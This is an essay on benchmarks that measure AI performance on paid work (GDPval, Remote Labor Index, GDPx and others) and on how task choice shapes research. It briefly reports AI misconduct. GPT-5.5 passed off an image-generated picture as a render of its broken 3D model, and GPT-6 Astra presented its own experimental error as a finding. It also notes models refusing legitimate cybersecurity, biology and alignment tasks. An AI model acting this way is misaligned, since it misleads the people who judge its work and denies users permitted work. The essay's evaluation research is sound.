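OpenAI took this approach in September 2025 with GDPval, a benchmark named after gross domestic product (GDP). OpenAI used official statistics to choose the occupations, starting with the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of American GDP. In each sector, it looked for the five occupations with the highest total wages among those that people do mostly on a computer. To identify these, it looked up each occupation's tasks in O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, and had GPT-4o label every task as digital or not. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, with important and frequent tasks given more weight.

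The benchmark introduced in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations, whose members together earn about $3 trillion a year. OpenAI recruited professionals with an average of 14 years of experience to write tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, usually with reference files, and the deliverable that the professional produced in response. There are 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation, and they take a professional about seven hours on average. OpenAI published 220 of them.

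*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, written by Brand and Burnham (2026) for the research group Epoch AI, compares three paid-work benchmarks. In one task it describes, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote for a possible customer. The model gets the customer's request and a spreadsheet of prices, looks up the relevant World Health Organization standards online, and returns an Excel file.

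Another professional from the same occupation grades the quote by reading the request and comparing two unlabelled deliverables, one from the model and one from the human expert. The grader picks the better one or declares a tie. The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which the grader judges the model's work at least as good as the expert's. OpenAI had each model attempt each of the 220 tasks three times and showed every attempt to three graders, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

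The graders could sometimes guess which deliverable came from a machine. OpenAI's models used a lot of dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so their verdicts depended a fair amount on personal taste.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model when GDPval launched, with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). Brand and Burnham considered GDPval the closest of their three benchmarks to saturation.

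OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave the model's results on about 40 measures, including several of professional work. It did not include GDPval, OpenAI's own broadest test of valuable work, even though OpenAI's president associated the model with AGI. The omission may be innocent, since a nearly saturated benchmark does little to advertise a new model and GDPval takes about 2,000 hours of professional grading per model.

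The testing company Artificial Analysis runs a cheaper version, GDPval-AA, which uses only the 220 public tasks. In early 2026 its grader was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which compared the models' deliverables with each other. Because no human deliverables are included, GDPval-AA ranks models but does not measure whether any of them matches a professional. In November 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 still ranked above the larger and more expensive Claude Fable 5.2 (Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

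### What a win or a loss means

A model can lose a comparison on GDPval and still produce usable work. Patwardhan and colleagues asked additional experts to review a sample of the tasks that GPT-5 had lost. They most often rated its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better, and in about 29%, the expert called it unfit for use. Graders had preferred GPT-5's work to the professional's 39% of the time, so it lost at most 61% of comparisons. Applying the 29% rate to those losses implies that at most about 18% of all its deliverables were unusable.

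The win-or-tie rate therefore understated how often someone could have used GPT-5's work. It also didn't show how serious the worst failures were. In around 3% of the losses, GPT-5's work was catastrophic, for example because it recommended fraud or gave a wrong diagnosis. Such failures made up as much as 2% of all deliverables, and few firms would keep an employee who made mistakes that serious that often.

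Some of the score depends on presentation. OpenAI wrote a long prompt that told GPT-5 to convert its documents to images and check them for cut-off text, ugly layouts and strange characters. GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points. Clients care about layout, so this improved the product, but it didn't make the model more intelligent.

The tasks also come with instructions, while office work often comes without them. In a separate experiment, OpenAI cut the prompts to 42% of their original length by removing details such as where in the files to find a figure or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the context. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that GDPval leaves out working out the context, as well as manual work, conversation with other people, proprietary software, and anything that depends on extensive unwritten knowledge.

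### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) appeared a month after GDPval. Its makers, the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, mostly bought work that freelancers had already done. They recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, paid them an average of $41 for each old project, and kept 240 of the 550 projects they collected, including a few from other sources. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) puts the total price of the work at $143,991. The median project cost $200 and took 11.5 hours, though some took more than 100.

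Each project has a brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable. One project is to make a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations of their features, based on photographs. Another is to arrange "Singin' in the Rain" for a particular set of instruments. The makers excluded work that requires talking to the client, physical labour, or a long wait for results, as improving a website's search ranking does. They keep 230 of the projects private.

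Three evaluators compare the model's deliverable with the professional's and vote. The model succeeds if its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's and a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which it succeeds. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports 94.4% agreement between evaluators, much higher than on GDPval. At launch, agreement was probably this high because most failures were obvious. Nearly half of the failed deliverables looked amateurish or even childlike, and more than a third were incomplete.

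| Date | Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% (reported) |

The July figure first appeared as 16.1%, the number in the newsletter Import AI (2026). According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, American export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects. A rate of 16.1% corresponds to 35 successes out of 218, and 15.8% to 38 out of 240, so Fable 5 presumably succeeded on three of the remaining 22.

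With 240 projects, each success adds about 0.4 percentage points to a model's score. Several of the early differences between models were only one project, but the increase with Fable 5 is much larger. If we treat the projects as a random sample of similar work, 38 successes are compatible with a true rate between about 12% and 21%, well above the earlier models' rates.

Part of the increase came from changes to the harness. In the first round, the makers' own harnesses allowed one hour per project and came with little of the relevant software. For the July round, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours of working time, and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Opus 4.8 reached only 8.3% with the same kind of harness as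 Fable 5, so the model matters too, although Fable 5 had a larger budget because it cost more to run.

That budget was up to $150 per project. If Fable 5 had spent all of it every time, each accepted deliverable would have cost about $950, while a professional's deliverable cost roughly $600 on average. The real cost was lower because most projects stayed under the limit, but someone would also have had to pick out the 16% of deliverables that were good enough.

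Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. Its reported automation rate of 41.3% on RLI would mean that the best rate had risen by a factor of 16 in just over a year. Scale Labs' leaderboard ends with the July results, so it doesn't show whether the new figure came from the same harness and the same kind of human grading. Mowshowitz, reviewing the model's official results, calls the gain large and important, and takes it to show that Fable 5.2 can handle previously impossible tasks.

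### One model, two very different scores

GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals in 71% of comparisons on GDPval but completed only 2.5% of the projects on RLI. It ran with more reasoning effort on GDPval, but that can hardly explain such a gap. Readers who saw only one of these results might have expected mass unemployment or seen no cause for concern, depending on which one it was.

Brand and Burnham also examined APEX-Agents, a benchmark by the recruiting company Mercor with tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The three benchmarks looked like this in February 2026:

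| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | RLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Files supplied | Only what is needed | Many irrelevant ones too | Only what is needed |
| Usual output | Office documents | Text answers | Images, video, audio, 3D models |
| Marking | Experts compare with human work | An AI checks a list of requirements | Experts compare with human work |
| Best score | 74% | 30% | 4% |

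**Task length** probably explains little of the gap between GDPval and RLI, although RLI projects take people four times as long. The best score on APEX-Agents was less than half of GDPval's, even though APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks. Models do worse on GDPval tasks that take people longer, but in RLI's July results the success rate was flat or even rose slightly with the professional's hours. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but fail to transcribe music that a skilled musician would write down quickly.

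Context cannot explain that gap either, since both benchmarks include exactly the files the job requires. It may help explain the low scores on APEX-Agents, where the right spreadsheet is mixed in with half-finished projects for other clients. Mercor also used language models to help make the tasks harder, so a score of 30% partly reflects what the designers chose to include. APEX-Agents is therefore good for distinguishing between models but gives a poor estimate of how much of a banker's work they can do.

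**File types** matter more. Making a video or a 3D model requires software that people operate by looking at a screen and moving a mouse, and models in 2025 were bad at this. Some programs were also unavailable to them. Photoshop, for example, does not run on the Linux computers used for the test. RLI's few early successes were mostly in sound, image generation, report writing and data retrieval, which a model can do with little use of such software. I expect GPT-5.2 would have scored far higher on an RLI made only of reports.

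**The grader** can change a score by a factor of nearly three. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for RLI and adjusted it until it agreed with human evaluators on older models, which scored around 3%. It then rated newer models far too high. It gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human evaluators, and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

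One of GPT-5.5's projects suggests how this can happen. The client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5's 3D model of the room was malformed, so it used an image generator to make the attractive picture it delivered. A good picture is normally evidence of a good 3D model, because people make the picture from the model. An evaluator who opens the 3D file notices that the picture didn't come from it, but an AI judge that is bad at using 3D software may never open the file.

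Agents' Last Exam, a 2026 benchmark, also gives much higher scores than RLI. OpenAI lists it under computer use and reports 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra, 55.5% for Claude Opus 5, 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 48.7% for Claude Fable 5, which is three times Fable 5's score on RLI. Like GDPval, Agents' Last Exam aims to cover many fields. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise both benchmarks for choosing fields by their share of GDP or by O*NET categories. They built a rival, GDPx, around the fields where they expect the best models to matter most.

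### Partial credit and accepted work

Graders for GDPval and RLI make one overall judgment of each deliverable. Other tests use a rubric, a list of requirements that are each worth some of the points.

One RLI client had an engagement ring with a rectangular, emerald-cut stone and wanted to see it with a marquise-cut stone, which is long and pointed at both ends. The job was to deliver a 3D model of the new ring and realistic pictures of it in rose gold and yellow gold. Here is an invented rubric for it, with marks for an imaginary deliverable:

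| Requirement | Points | Earned |
|---|---|---|
| The 3D file opens | 1 | 1 |
| The stone is marquise-cut | 2 | 2 |
| The measurements match the specification | 2 | 2 |
| The band matches the original ring | 1 | 1 |
| There is a picture in rose gold | 1 | 1 |
| There is a picture in yellow gold | 1 | 1 |
| The pictures look realistic | 1 | 1 |
| The prongs suit the new stone | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **10** | **9** |

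The tips of a marquise stone chip easily, so jewellers usually cover them with V-shaped prongs, the small claws that hold it in place. This design has plain rounded prongs instead. It earns 90%, but a client who knows about rings would send it back. Fable 5's actual design had a similar fault. The Center for AI Safety thought it was much better than the rings from earlier models, but that the rounded prongs made it unprofessional, and would not have accepted it as finished work.

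One could give the prongs five points instead of one, but the same problem would arise with any other essential requirement. A rubric can also miss a flaw because none of its items cover it. Mazeika and colleagues tried rubrics for RLI and abandoned them because a deliverable, especially in design, could meet every listed requirement and still fall below a professional standard.

The gap between points and acceptance is largest for jobs with many essential requirements. Suppose a job has ten, the client insists on all of them, and a model meets each one independently with the same probability:

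| Average rubric score | Jobs accepted |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 83% | 16% |
| 92% | 43% |
| 99% | 90% |

Real failures tend to cluster in the same jobs, so more jobs would pass than the table suggests. But the table shows that a modest improvement in reliability can produce a very large rise in accepted work. The step from 83% to 92% roughly reproduces the reported jump on RLI from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2. Low acceptance rates are therefore weak evidence that automation is far away. In early 2026, a rubric would probably have given more warning of what was coming than RLI's 4% did.

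Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results with a rubric. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements Epoch would apply to an employee. Yet Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task.

GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set the limit on the length of their answers too low, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. That conclusion was wrong, and a reader who relied on it would have been better off without the report, even though GPT-6 Astra could earn credit for designing the experiment, running it and writing it up.

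These scores are a poor measure of how much of Epoch's work machines can do, partly because Epoch removed a task from the test once a model could do it. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that task. Removing such tasks keeps the test useful for finding weaknesses, but the score could stay at 65% for years while models took over more and more of Epoch's work. A follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models, including the two newest, and again none met the standard for an employee.

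Scoring with rubrics can also rank models differently from having people or judges compare whole deliverables. On AA-Briefcase, another test of office work, Fable 5.2 meets more of the written requirements than Opus 5.5, but Opus 5.5 is slightly ahead when a judge compares their work directly. Opus 5.5 has a head-to-head rating of 1,800, and Fable 5.2 has 1,785 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). On the usual scale for such ratings, Opus 5.5 would win about 52% of the time.

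Work that a client would reject can still save time, if it is quick to check and fix. Patwardhan and colleagues worked out how much for GDPval. A professional needed 404 minutes for an average task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt, while GPT-5 took under five minutes to produce one. If the professional reviews GPT-5's attempt and redoes the task whenever it is not good enough, the expected time is

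5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes.

GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast as the professional, but using it this way cut the total time by only 11%. With the older GPT-4o, whose work graders preferred 12.5% of the time, reviewing the output took more time than the model saved. The calculation slightly understates the savings, since a professional can often repair a bad draft instead of starting again. Even if every draft were good enough, the task would still take about 114 minutes if someone had to check it, so much of the benefit of a very reliable model would come from no longer having to check.

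### Letting the judge choose the work

All these benchmarks fix their tasks in advance, which leaves them open to adversarial Goodhart. Keeping most of RLI's projects private doesn't prevent this, because a lab can still train on similar ones.

The Turing-AGI Test, a proposal published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, is meant to avoid this by having judges choose the work during the test. As in Turing's game, the subject may be a person or a machine. The judge sets up work that can be done through an ordinary computer, and the machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled professional. For example, a judge might train the subject to answer a company's calls, then correct its mistakes as it takes them.

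A lab cannot buy imitations of tasks that nobody has thought of yet. It can still train on the kinds of work that judges are likely to choose, but because it doesn't know which ones they will choose, it has to prepare its model for a very wide range of jobs or make it good at learning new ones. This is close to what Nilsson wanted from his errand robot. A judge who includes a period of training also tests the model's ability to learn from instruction, which GDPval and RLI barely test.

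The other forms of Goodhart's law still apply. Judges may still be too impressed by polished slides, and chance affects the results more because each test takes so long that fewer can be run. If ten judges each set one job and a model passes seven, its true success rate could be from about 40% to 90%. RLI needed 240 projects to get a margin of error of four or five points either way.

Comparisons also become difficult. If one judge asks for a tax return and another for a marketing campaign, a difference between two models may reflect only the difference between the jobs. Judges could make the comparison fair by giving the same new job to several models and a few professionals at once. But the job would no longer be new when the next model came out, and the organisers would have to pay for new work, judges and professionals every time. A lab that wants to test a model every week during training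 will probably keep using a fixed set of tasks.

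## 2025 to 2026: which work gets measured

Any fixed set of tasks must leave out most of the world's work, and labs then have little reason to improve at the work that is missing. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom studied the same problem in wages in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). One of their examples was the dispute over whether American schools should pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

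### Rewarding one task out of two

In a simple version of their model, an employer wants a worker to do two tasks but can measure only one. The pay is a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to the measured result. The worker enjoys working up to a point, so a fixed wage alone gets a reasonable amount of work, divided between the tasks as the employer asks. With any bonus, only time on the measured task earns extra money, so the worker spends every hour on it. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best bonus is zero.

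Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why contracts for renovating a house rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and unpleasant. A builder with such a bonus would hurry and might neglect courtesy and attention to detail, which the owner has no good way to measure. Contracts for commercial buildings often reward punctuality, because the buyers can specify and check the quality they want. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the rewards should be for other tasks that compete for the same time.

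A lab has to divide its researchers and computing power in a similar way. Suppose it has ten units of effort, and puts e1 into measured paid work and e2 into an unmeasured ability, such as learning from a few examples. Let the true value of the result be

value = √e1 + √e2.

Because of the square roots, the first units of effort on either one achieve more than later units. An even split gives the best possible value, 4.47. Putting everything into measured work gives 3.16, or 29% less, but a lab whose investors look only at the paid-work score would choose it.

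This assumes no transfer. Now let a fraction s of the effort on measured work also raise the unmeasured ability:

value = √e1 + √(e2 + s × e1).

| s | Best effort on measured work | Value of the best split | Value with all effort on measured work | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 4.47 | 3.16 | 29% |
| 0.1 | 5.8 | 4.59 | 4.16 | 9% |
| 0.2 | 6.9 | 4.74 | 4.58 | 4% |
| 0.3 | 8.4 | 4.93 | 4.89 | 1% |
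| 0.38 or more | 10 | 5.11 or more | the same | none |

At the threshold, a lab that has put all its effort into measured work would gain nothing by moving a little of it elsewhere. This happens when √s = 1 − s, or s ≈ 0.38. Above that level, a lab that cares only about its paid-work score makes the same choice as one that cares about both abilities.

The exact numbers depend on the formula. If each ability were useless without the other, the value might be √(e1 × (e2 + s × e1)). The threshold would then be 0.5, and at s = 0.1 the lab that put everything into measured work would lose 40% of the possible value instead of 9%. But with either formula, the harm from a narrow target shrinks as transfer grows. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly found that schools should reward test scores more strongly if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking.

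An employer can cut a bonus that does harm, but nobody can similarly reduce the influence of paid-work scores, because thousands of investors, customers and journalists each decide how much attention to give them. Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy, which is easier to copy, is to give one worker the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another worker the rest. A lab could similarly keep a separate team for research that doesn't raise any benchmark score.

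The same conflict arises within paid work, since some jobs are much easier to test than others.

### Programming and management

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, compared what AI benchmarks test with what Americans do for a living. They collected 72,342 tasks from 43 benchmarks for agents, which are systems that carry out a task step by step in a setting such as a web browser or a desktop computer. To keep a few huge benchmarks from dominating, they sampled each one until new tasks stopped adding new kinds of work, which left 10,288 tasks.

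They then had GPT-5 match every sampled task to the fields and skills in O*NET, which covers 1,016 occupations. A task could match several fields. Human annotators who checked a sample of the matches agreed with the model about 90% of the time. They took the number of workers and the typical salary in each occupation from government statistics, and used a second model to label O*NET's own tasks as digital or physical.

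The benchmark tasks were overwhelmingly concentrated in computing and mathematics, and were mostly programming. That field accounts for 7.6% of American employment. It would be unsurprising if benchmarks for software agents left out roofing, but they also left out a lot of work that people do at a computer:

| Field | Share of the work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
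| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
| Law | 70% | 0.3% |

Benchmarks also covered skills unevenly. They concentrated on getting information and working with computers, which make up 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when each occupation is weighted by the skill's importance to it. They hardly tested dealing with other people, which is part of nearly every job.

Wang and colleagues conclude that "methodological convenience" determines what benchmarks test more than employment or economic value does. Benchmark builders favour work for which they can easily write instructions and check the answer. The figures for management support this conclusion. Managers are well paid and do most of their work on computers, so builders would have tested management heavily if they were choosing work by its economic value.

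However, the study does not measure how easy each kind of work is to grade, so the explanation is an inference from the pattern. Benchmark builders are often programmers and tend to test the work they know. Programmers were also among the first to pay for AI tools. Both facts would lead to many programming benchmarks even if all kinds of work were equally easy to grade.

Another weakness of the count is that it treats a benchmark nobody uses the same as one that every lab reports. But a widely used ranking shows a similar emphasis. The index described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives coding 25% of the total weight, the same as all other knowledge work combined.

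The explanation from convenience is more plausible because some kinds of work are much easier to grade than others. A programmer who fixes a bug can run tests in seconds, at almost no cost, to learn whether the program now works. A comparison on GDPval needs a professional's time and judgement. The result of closing a branch office may take a year to appear, and nobody can observe what would have happened if the office had stayed open. These differences matter most during training, when a lab may need millions of grades.

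At a 2026 conference, a speaker named Cai predicted the order in which professions would become training data, based largely on how easily a machine's work in each can be verified. AI Engineer (2026) summarises the order as code and search, then finance, healthcare and law, then cybersecurity, biology and scientific discovery, and finally taste. This is a market forecast, and some parts of every profession are easier to verify than others, as a lawyer's citations are easier to check than her advice to settle a case.

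Benchmark builders can overcome the bias by paying for professionals' time, as OpenAI did for GDPval. Its 220 public tasks covered a wider range of skills than any of the other 42 benchmarks, some of which had thousands of tasks.

### Mercor's map

Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* measures how much American work has any useful test. Mercor chose 29 benchmarks of realistic work that the leading models have not yet saturated. Like Wang and colleagues, Mercor used a language model to match each prompt to tasks in O*NET, and it counted a task as covered if at least five prompts matched it.

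By that standard, the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5%. Only 208 of 923 occupations have any covered tasks, and six of the 22 job families have none. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no coverage. That total includes physical work, so the figure for office work would be lower.

| Family of jobs | Occupations with a covered task |
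|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 29 of 36 |
| Law | 5 of 7 |
| Business and finance | 33 of 48 |
| Management | 21 of 56 |
| Education and libraries | 9 of 62 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 |

Mercor also found that, among tasks language models could plausibly help with, those in occupations with higher total wages are more likely to be covered by benchmarks, which complicates the argument from convenience. There are many tests of lawyers' tasks but hardly any of legal secretaries' or court clerks' tasks, although AI could affect all three occupations. Mercor infers that benchmark builders are targeting the largest labour markets first.

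Both accounts may be right. Wang and colleagues count the test examples in each broad field, and programming has by far the most. Mercor limited the number of benchmarks from each family of jobs because popular benchmarks contain so much software engineering, so its map shows what happens in the rest of the economy but not how far programming dominates. Ease of grading may determine which fields benchmark builders test most, while money influences which occupations they choose within a field.

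Mercor has a commercial interest in which work gets measured, because it pays professionals to help train and test models and sells the results to AI developers. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, its chief executive, Foody (2026), reports a network of more than five million experts and a valuation of $20 billion, and says that every job in the economy will need its own agents. A map on which 90% of working hours lack a good test also identifies work for which Mercor could sell tests.

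That does not make the map wrong. Mercor acknowledges that an incomplete list of benchmarks makes coverage look too low, and that leaving out saturated benchmarks hides some of the work models already do well. The conflict of interest is more serious when the company that supplies a benchmark also sells the training data. According to AI Engineer's summary of the talk, this makes verification less trustworthy.

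The choice of tasks can change the results even when the occupations stay the same. Mercor wrote new tasks for GDPval's 44 occupations and kept them private. Claude Opus 5 scored 85.6% on the public tasks and 62.9% on the new ones. Of the five models listed, Claude Fable 5 scored lowest on the public tasks, at 78.6%, but highest on the new ones, at 65.3%. Labs may have trained on work resembling the public tasks, or Mercor's tasks may be harder, but greater difficulty alone would not obviously explain this change in ranking.

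### GDPx and the first trillion dollars

Wang and colleagues want benchmarks to track employment and wages more closely. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), writing in *GDPx* for the chip and AI research company SemiAnalysis, think this is the wrong aim. They expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few sectors where the best models earn back their high price, so they think a benchmark of the best models should concentrate on those sectors.

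SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* covers eleven domains: chip design, cybersecurity, biology, finance, law, quantitative trading, hardware design, materials science, software engineering, alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) and recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI). SemiAnalysis deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. *GDPx* lists 206 tasks from 14 specialised data companies, an average of about 19 per domain.

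When GDPx appeared in early November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 12%. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra 9.6%. If each task counts equally, the gap between Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra was only about five tasks. Later that month, Kan and colleagues reported 19.3% for the newly released GPT-6.2 Astra and 16.4% for Claude Fable 5.2.

The low scores come partly from the grading. In law and finance, GDPx gives no partial credit by default, and almost every model scored zero at launch. Safety filters also lower the scores, because some models refuse tasks in cybersecurity, biology and alignment. Kan and colleagues publish a second ranking without those domains. They think either ranking could be correct, depending on whether the reader wants to know how useful or how intelligent a model is. A refusal makes a model less useful to a customer, but it doesn't show that the model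 is incapable of the task.

#### The case for a narrow test

The best models are expensive, and most work does not need them. If a cheap model processes invoices correctly 98% of the time and the best model 99%, few firms will pay ten times as much for the difference. They might well pay it in chip design, where a mistake found after manufacturing can cost millions of dollars. Kan and colleagues observe that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. Testing the newest models on such tasks would reveal little about what the models add.

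Wages can also understate the importance of a job. Chip designers are a tiny part of the workforce, but improvements in their work make data centres more productive. An advance in AI research could help with every other job on the list. Both fields would count for almost nothing in a benchmark weighted by employment.

Concentrating on a few fields also makes it easier to write good tasks. When a model fails a difficult task, it takes expertise to tell whether the work was hard or the task was unfair. SemiAnalysis had 206 tasks, which was enough to cover eleven fields in some depth but far too few to do the same for all of O*NET.

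#### The case against it

Revenue from AI is a poor guide to the value of work. Quantitative trading is one of the eleven domains, and much of what a successful trader earns comes from other traders. A fund might pay a lot for a slightly better trading model that brings few benefits to anyone outside the fund. An excellent model for teachers, on the other hand, could bring in very little money if competition drove down its price.

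The forecast about the first trillion dollars could also be partly self-fulfilling. If labs train on the eleven domains because a prominent benchmark tests them, models will improve and sales will grow there first. Judging by later revenue, SemiAnalysis would then appear to have chosen the right domains, even if labs could have earned more by putting the same effort into insurance.

The difficulty is greater still because Kan and colleagues want GDPx to be the world's best measure of "general agentic capabilities". They may assume that a model able to design a chip can also handle an insurance claim. That kind of assumption is safer for people than for machines, whose strengths on the Remote Labor Index were very uneven.

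Surge AI, another company that sells training data, made nearly the opposite choice with GDP.pdf, a benchmark that tests what it calls "unsexy-but-essential" work on long documents in ten fields, including insurance, real estate, construction and human resources. GPT-5.5 did best in the launch results, meeting 77% of the individual requirements but meeting all of them on only 25% of the tasks. Newer models presumably do better, but at least until recently, routine work in the neglected industries was hard enough to separate the leading models.

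### Failing on its own terms

Critics of the economic definition usually object that paid work is a poor proxy for general intelligence, but the choice of tasks is a problem even for someone who cares only about paid work. OpenAI's charter refers to *most* economically valuable work, while benchmarks tend to test the work that is easiest to grade or, in the case of GDPx, the work SemiAnalysis expects to be most lucrative for AI companies.

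Suppose a model can do half the work in computing and mathematics, and a year of training raises that to 90%. Benchmarks would show a 40-point improvement. But since the field has 7.6% of American jobs, the share of all work the model can do would rise by only about 3 percentage points (0.076 × 40). A 3.3-point improvement across the other 92.4% of jobs would have the same effect but would barely show up on most benchmarks. Weighting by wages would increase computing's share, because programmers are well paid, but it would still be a small part of the total.

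If Mercor's estimate is roughly right, a model that passed every test in all 29 benchmarks would have demonstrated its skill only on tasks that take up about a tenth of American working hours. A claim that it could do most work would then depend on indirect evidence about the other nine-tenths.

This is a correctable weakness in how people apply the economic definition. Nilsson's employment test and GDPval both start from official data on jobs, which leaves less room to pick convenient jobs. An economic definition with a proper sample of occupations would be much harder to satisfy through better programming alone. It would also be slow and costly to test, which is why labs and benchmark builders keep returning to work that a computer can grade.

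### Does software skill cover the rest?

Wang and colleagues concede that progress in programming could speed up work in other fields, because people use software for tasks in almost all of them. A model can write a short program to reconcile an accountant's two ledgers or clean up a biologist's laboratory data. A model that programs well can also operate much of office workers' software through code, without clicking through the menus.

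A model can also change a job by writing software for it, without imitating the person who does it. A small clinic that could never afford custom software might now ask a model to build a system that schedules appointments and sends reminders. That system would take over part of a receptionist's work, even though no benchmark had tested the model on that work. If this happens widely, the figure of 7.6% of employment greatly understates how much work the programming benchmarks are relevant to.

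In the example of the lab with ten units of effort, the reply is that s is high for software. This is convincing for work that is mainly data handling, but less so where the hard part is something else. For example, a program can draw up a rota for a hospital ward, but the ward manager still has to persuade two nurses who have fallen out to share the night shift. Wang and colleagues similarly doubt that general programming tests capture what is particular to other fields.

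The GDPx results offer a small hint that a model's skill at software can differ from its skill at other demanding work. GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest overall score, yet Kan and colleagues describe it as bad at software engineering. Models from the same developer also sometimes share strengths and weaknesses, which suggests that these depend partly on what the developer chose to train. The evidence is thin, with about 19 tasks in each domain. It is also compatible with a good deal of transfer, because training on software might have improved Astra at everything while other training improved it more.

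## 2020 to 2026: effects on research priorities

Gaps in the benchmarks affect research only if labs use the scores to decide what to work on. The ideal test would compare labs that differ only in how they define AGI, but no such labs exist. The available evidence comes from published papers and from what AI companies buy and advertise.

### Is AI research becoming narrower?

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, asked whether the AI field was committing too early to deep learning, as car makers arguably did with the combustion engine. Deep learning is the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data. They took 1.84 million preprints posted up to August 2020, picked out those about AI, and used a program to sort the words in the abstracts into several hundred topics.

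One of their measures of diversity is roughly the average distance between the topics of two papers picked at random:

diversity = sum over all ordered pairs of topics of [share of the first × share of the second × distance between them].

If half of a field's papers are about neural networks, half are about logic, and the distance between the two topics is 1, the field's diversity is 0.5. With a 90 to 10 split, the diversity is 0.18.

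By this measure, the diversity of AI research increased greatly after 2012 and then plateaued from 2017, though some robustness checks showed a decline instead. OpenAI's charter can't have caused the plateau, because it was published in April 2018.

When Klinger and colleagues compared equal-sized samples of papers published after 2015, those involving companies were less diverse on every measure. Companies published relatively more on advertising, recommendation systems and graphics chips, while universities published more on health, law and ethics. This difference appears to reflect companies' commercial interests.

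A comparison of 188 individual organisations, adjusted for how much each published, gave weaker results. Being a company was associated with lower diversity in 15 of 18 regressions, but the effect was more than two standard errors from zero in only five. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft. Some of the narrowness may therefore come from both companies and universities concentrating on a method that was working.

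More recent work suggests that the concentration has continued. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the vocabulary of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. Computer science papers became more alike throughout the period, while physics and mathematics papers hardly changed. The trend began long before ChatGPT and has slowed slightly since 2021.

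Two cautions apply. Biomedical papers also seemed to converge, but much of the apparent convergence disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues filtered out 105 stock phrases, such as those in licensing statements. Computer science is also much broader than AI, so its papers would become more alike if more of them were about AI, even if AI research itself stayed as varied as before.

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted topics at five leading AI conferences. Fewer than 340 papers in 2022 had language models among their keywords, or under 4% of the total. By 2025 there were 3,720, or 19%. But the conferences accepted more than twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so the number of papers on other topics also rose, from about 8,400 to 16,080, even though their share fell.

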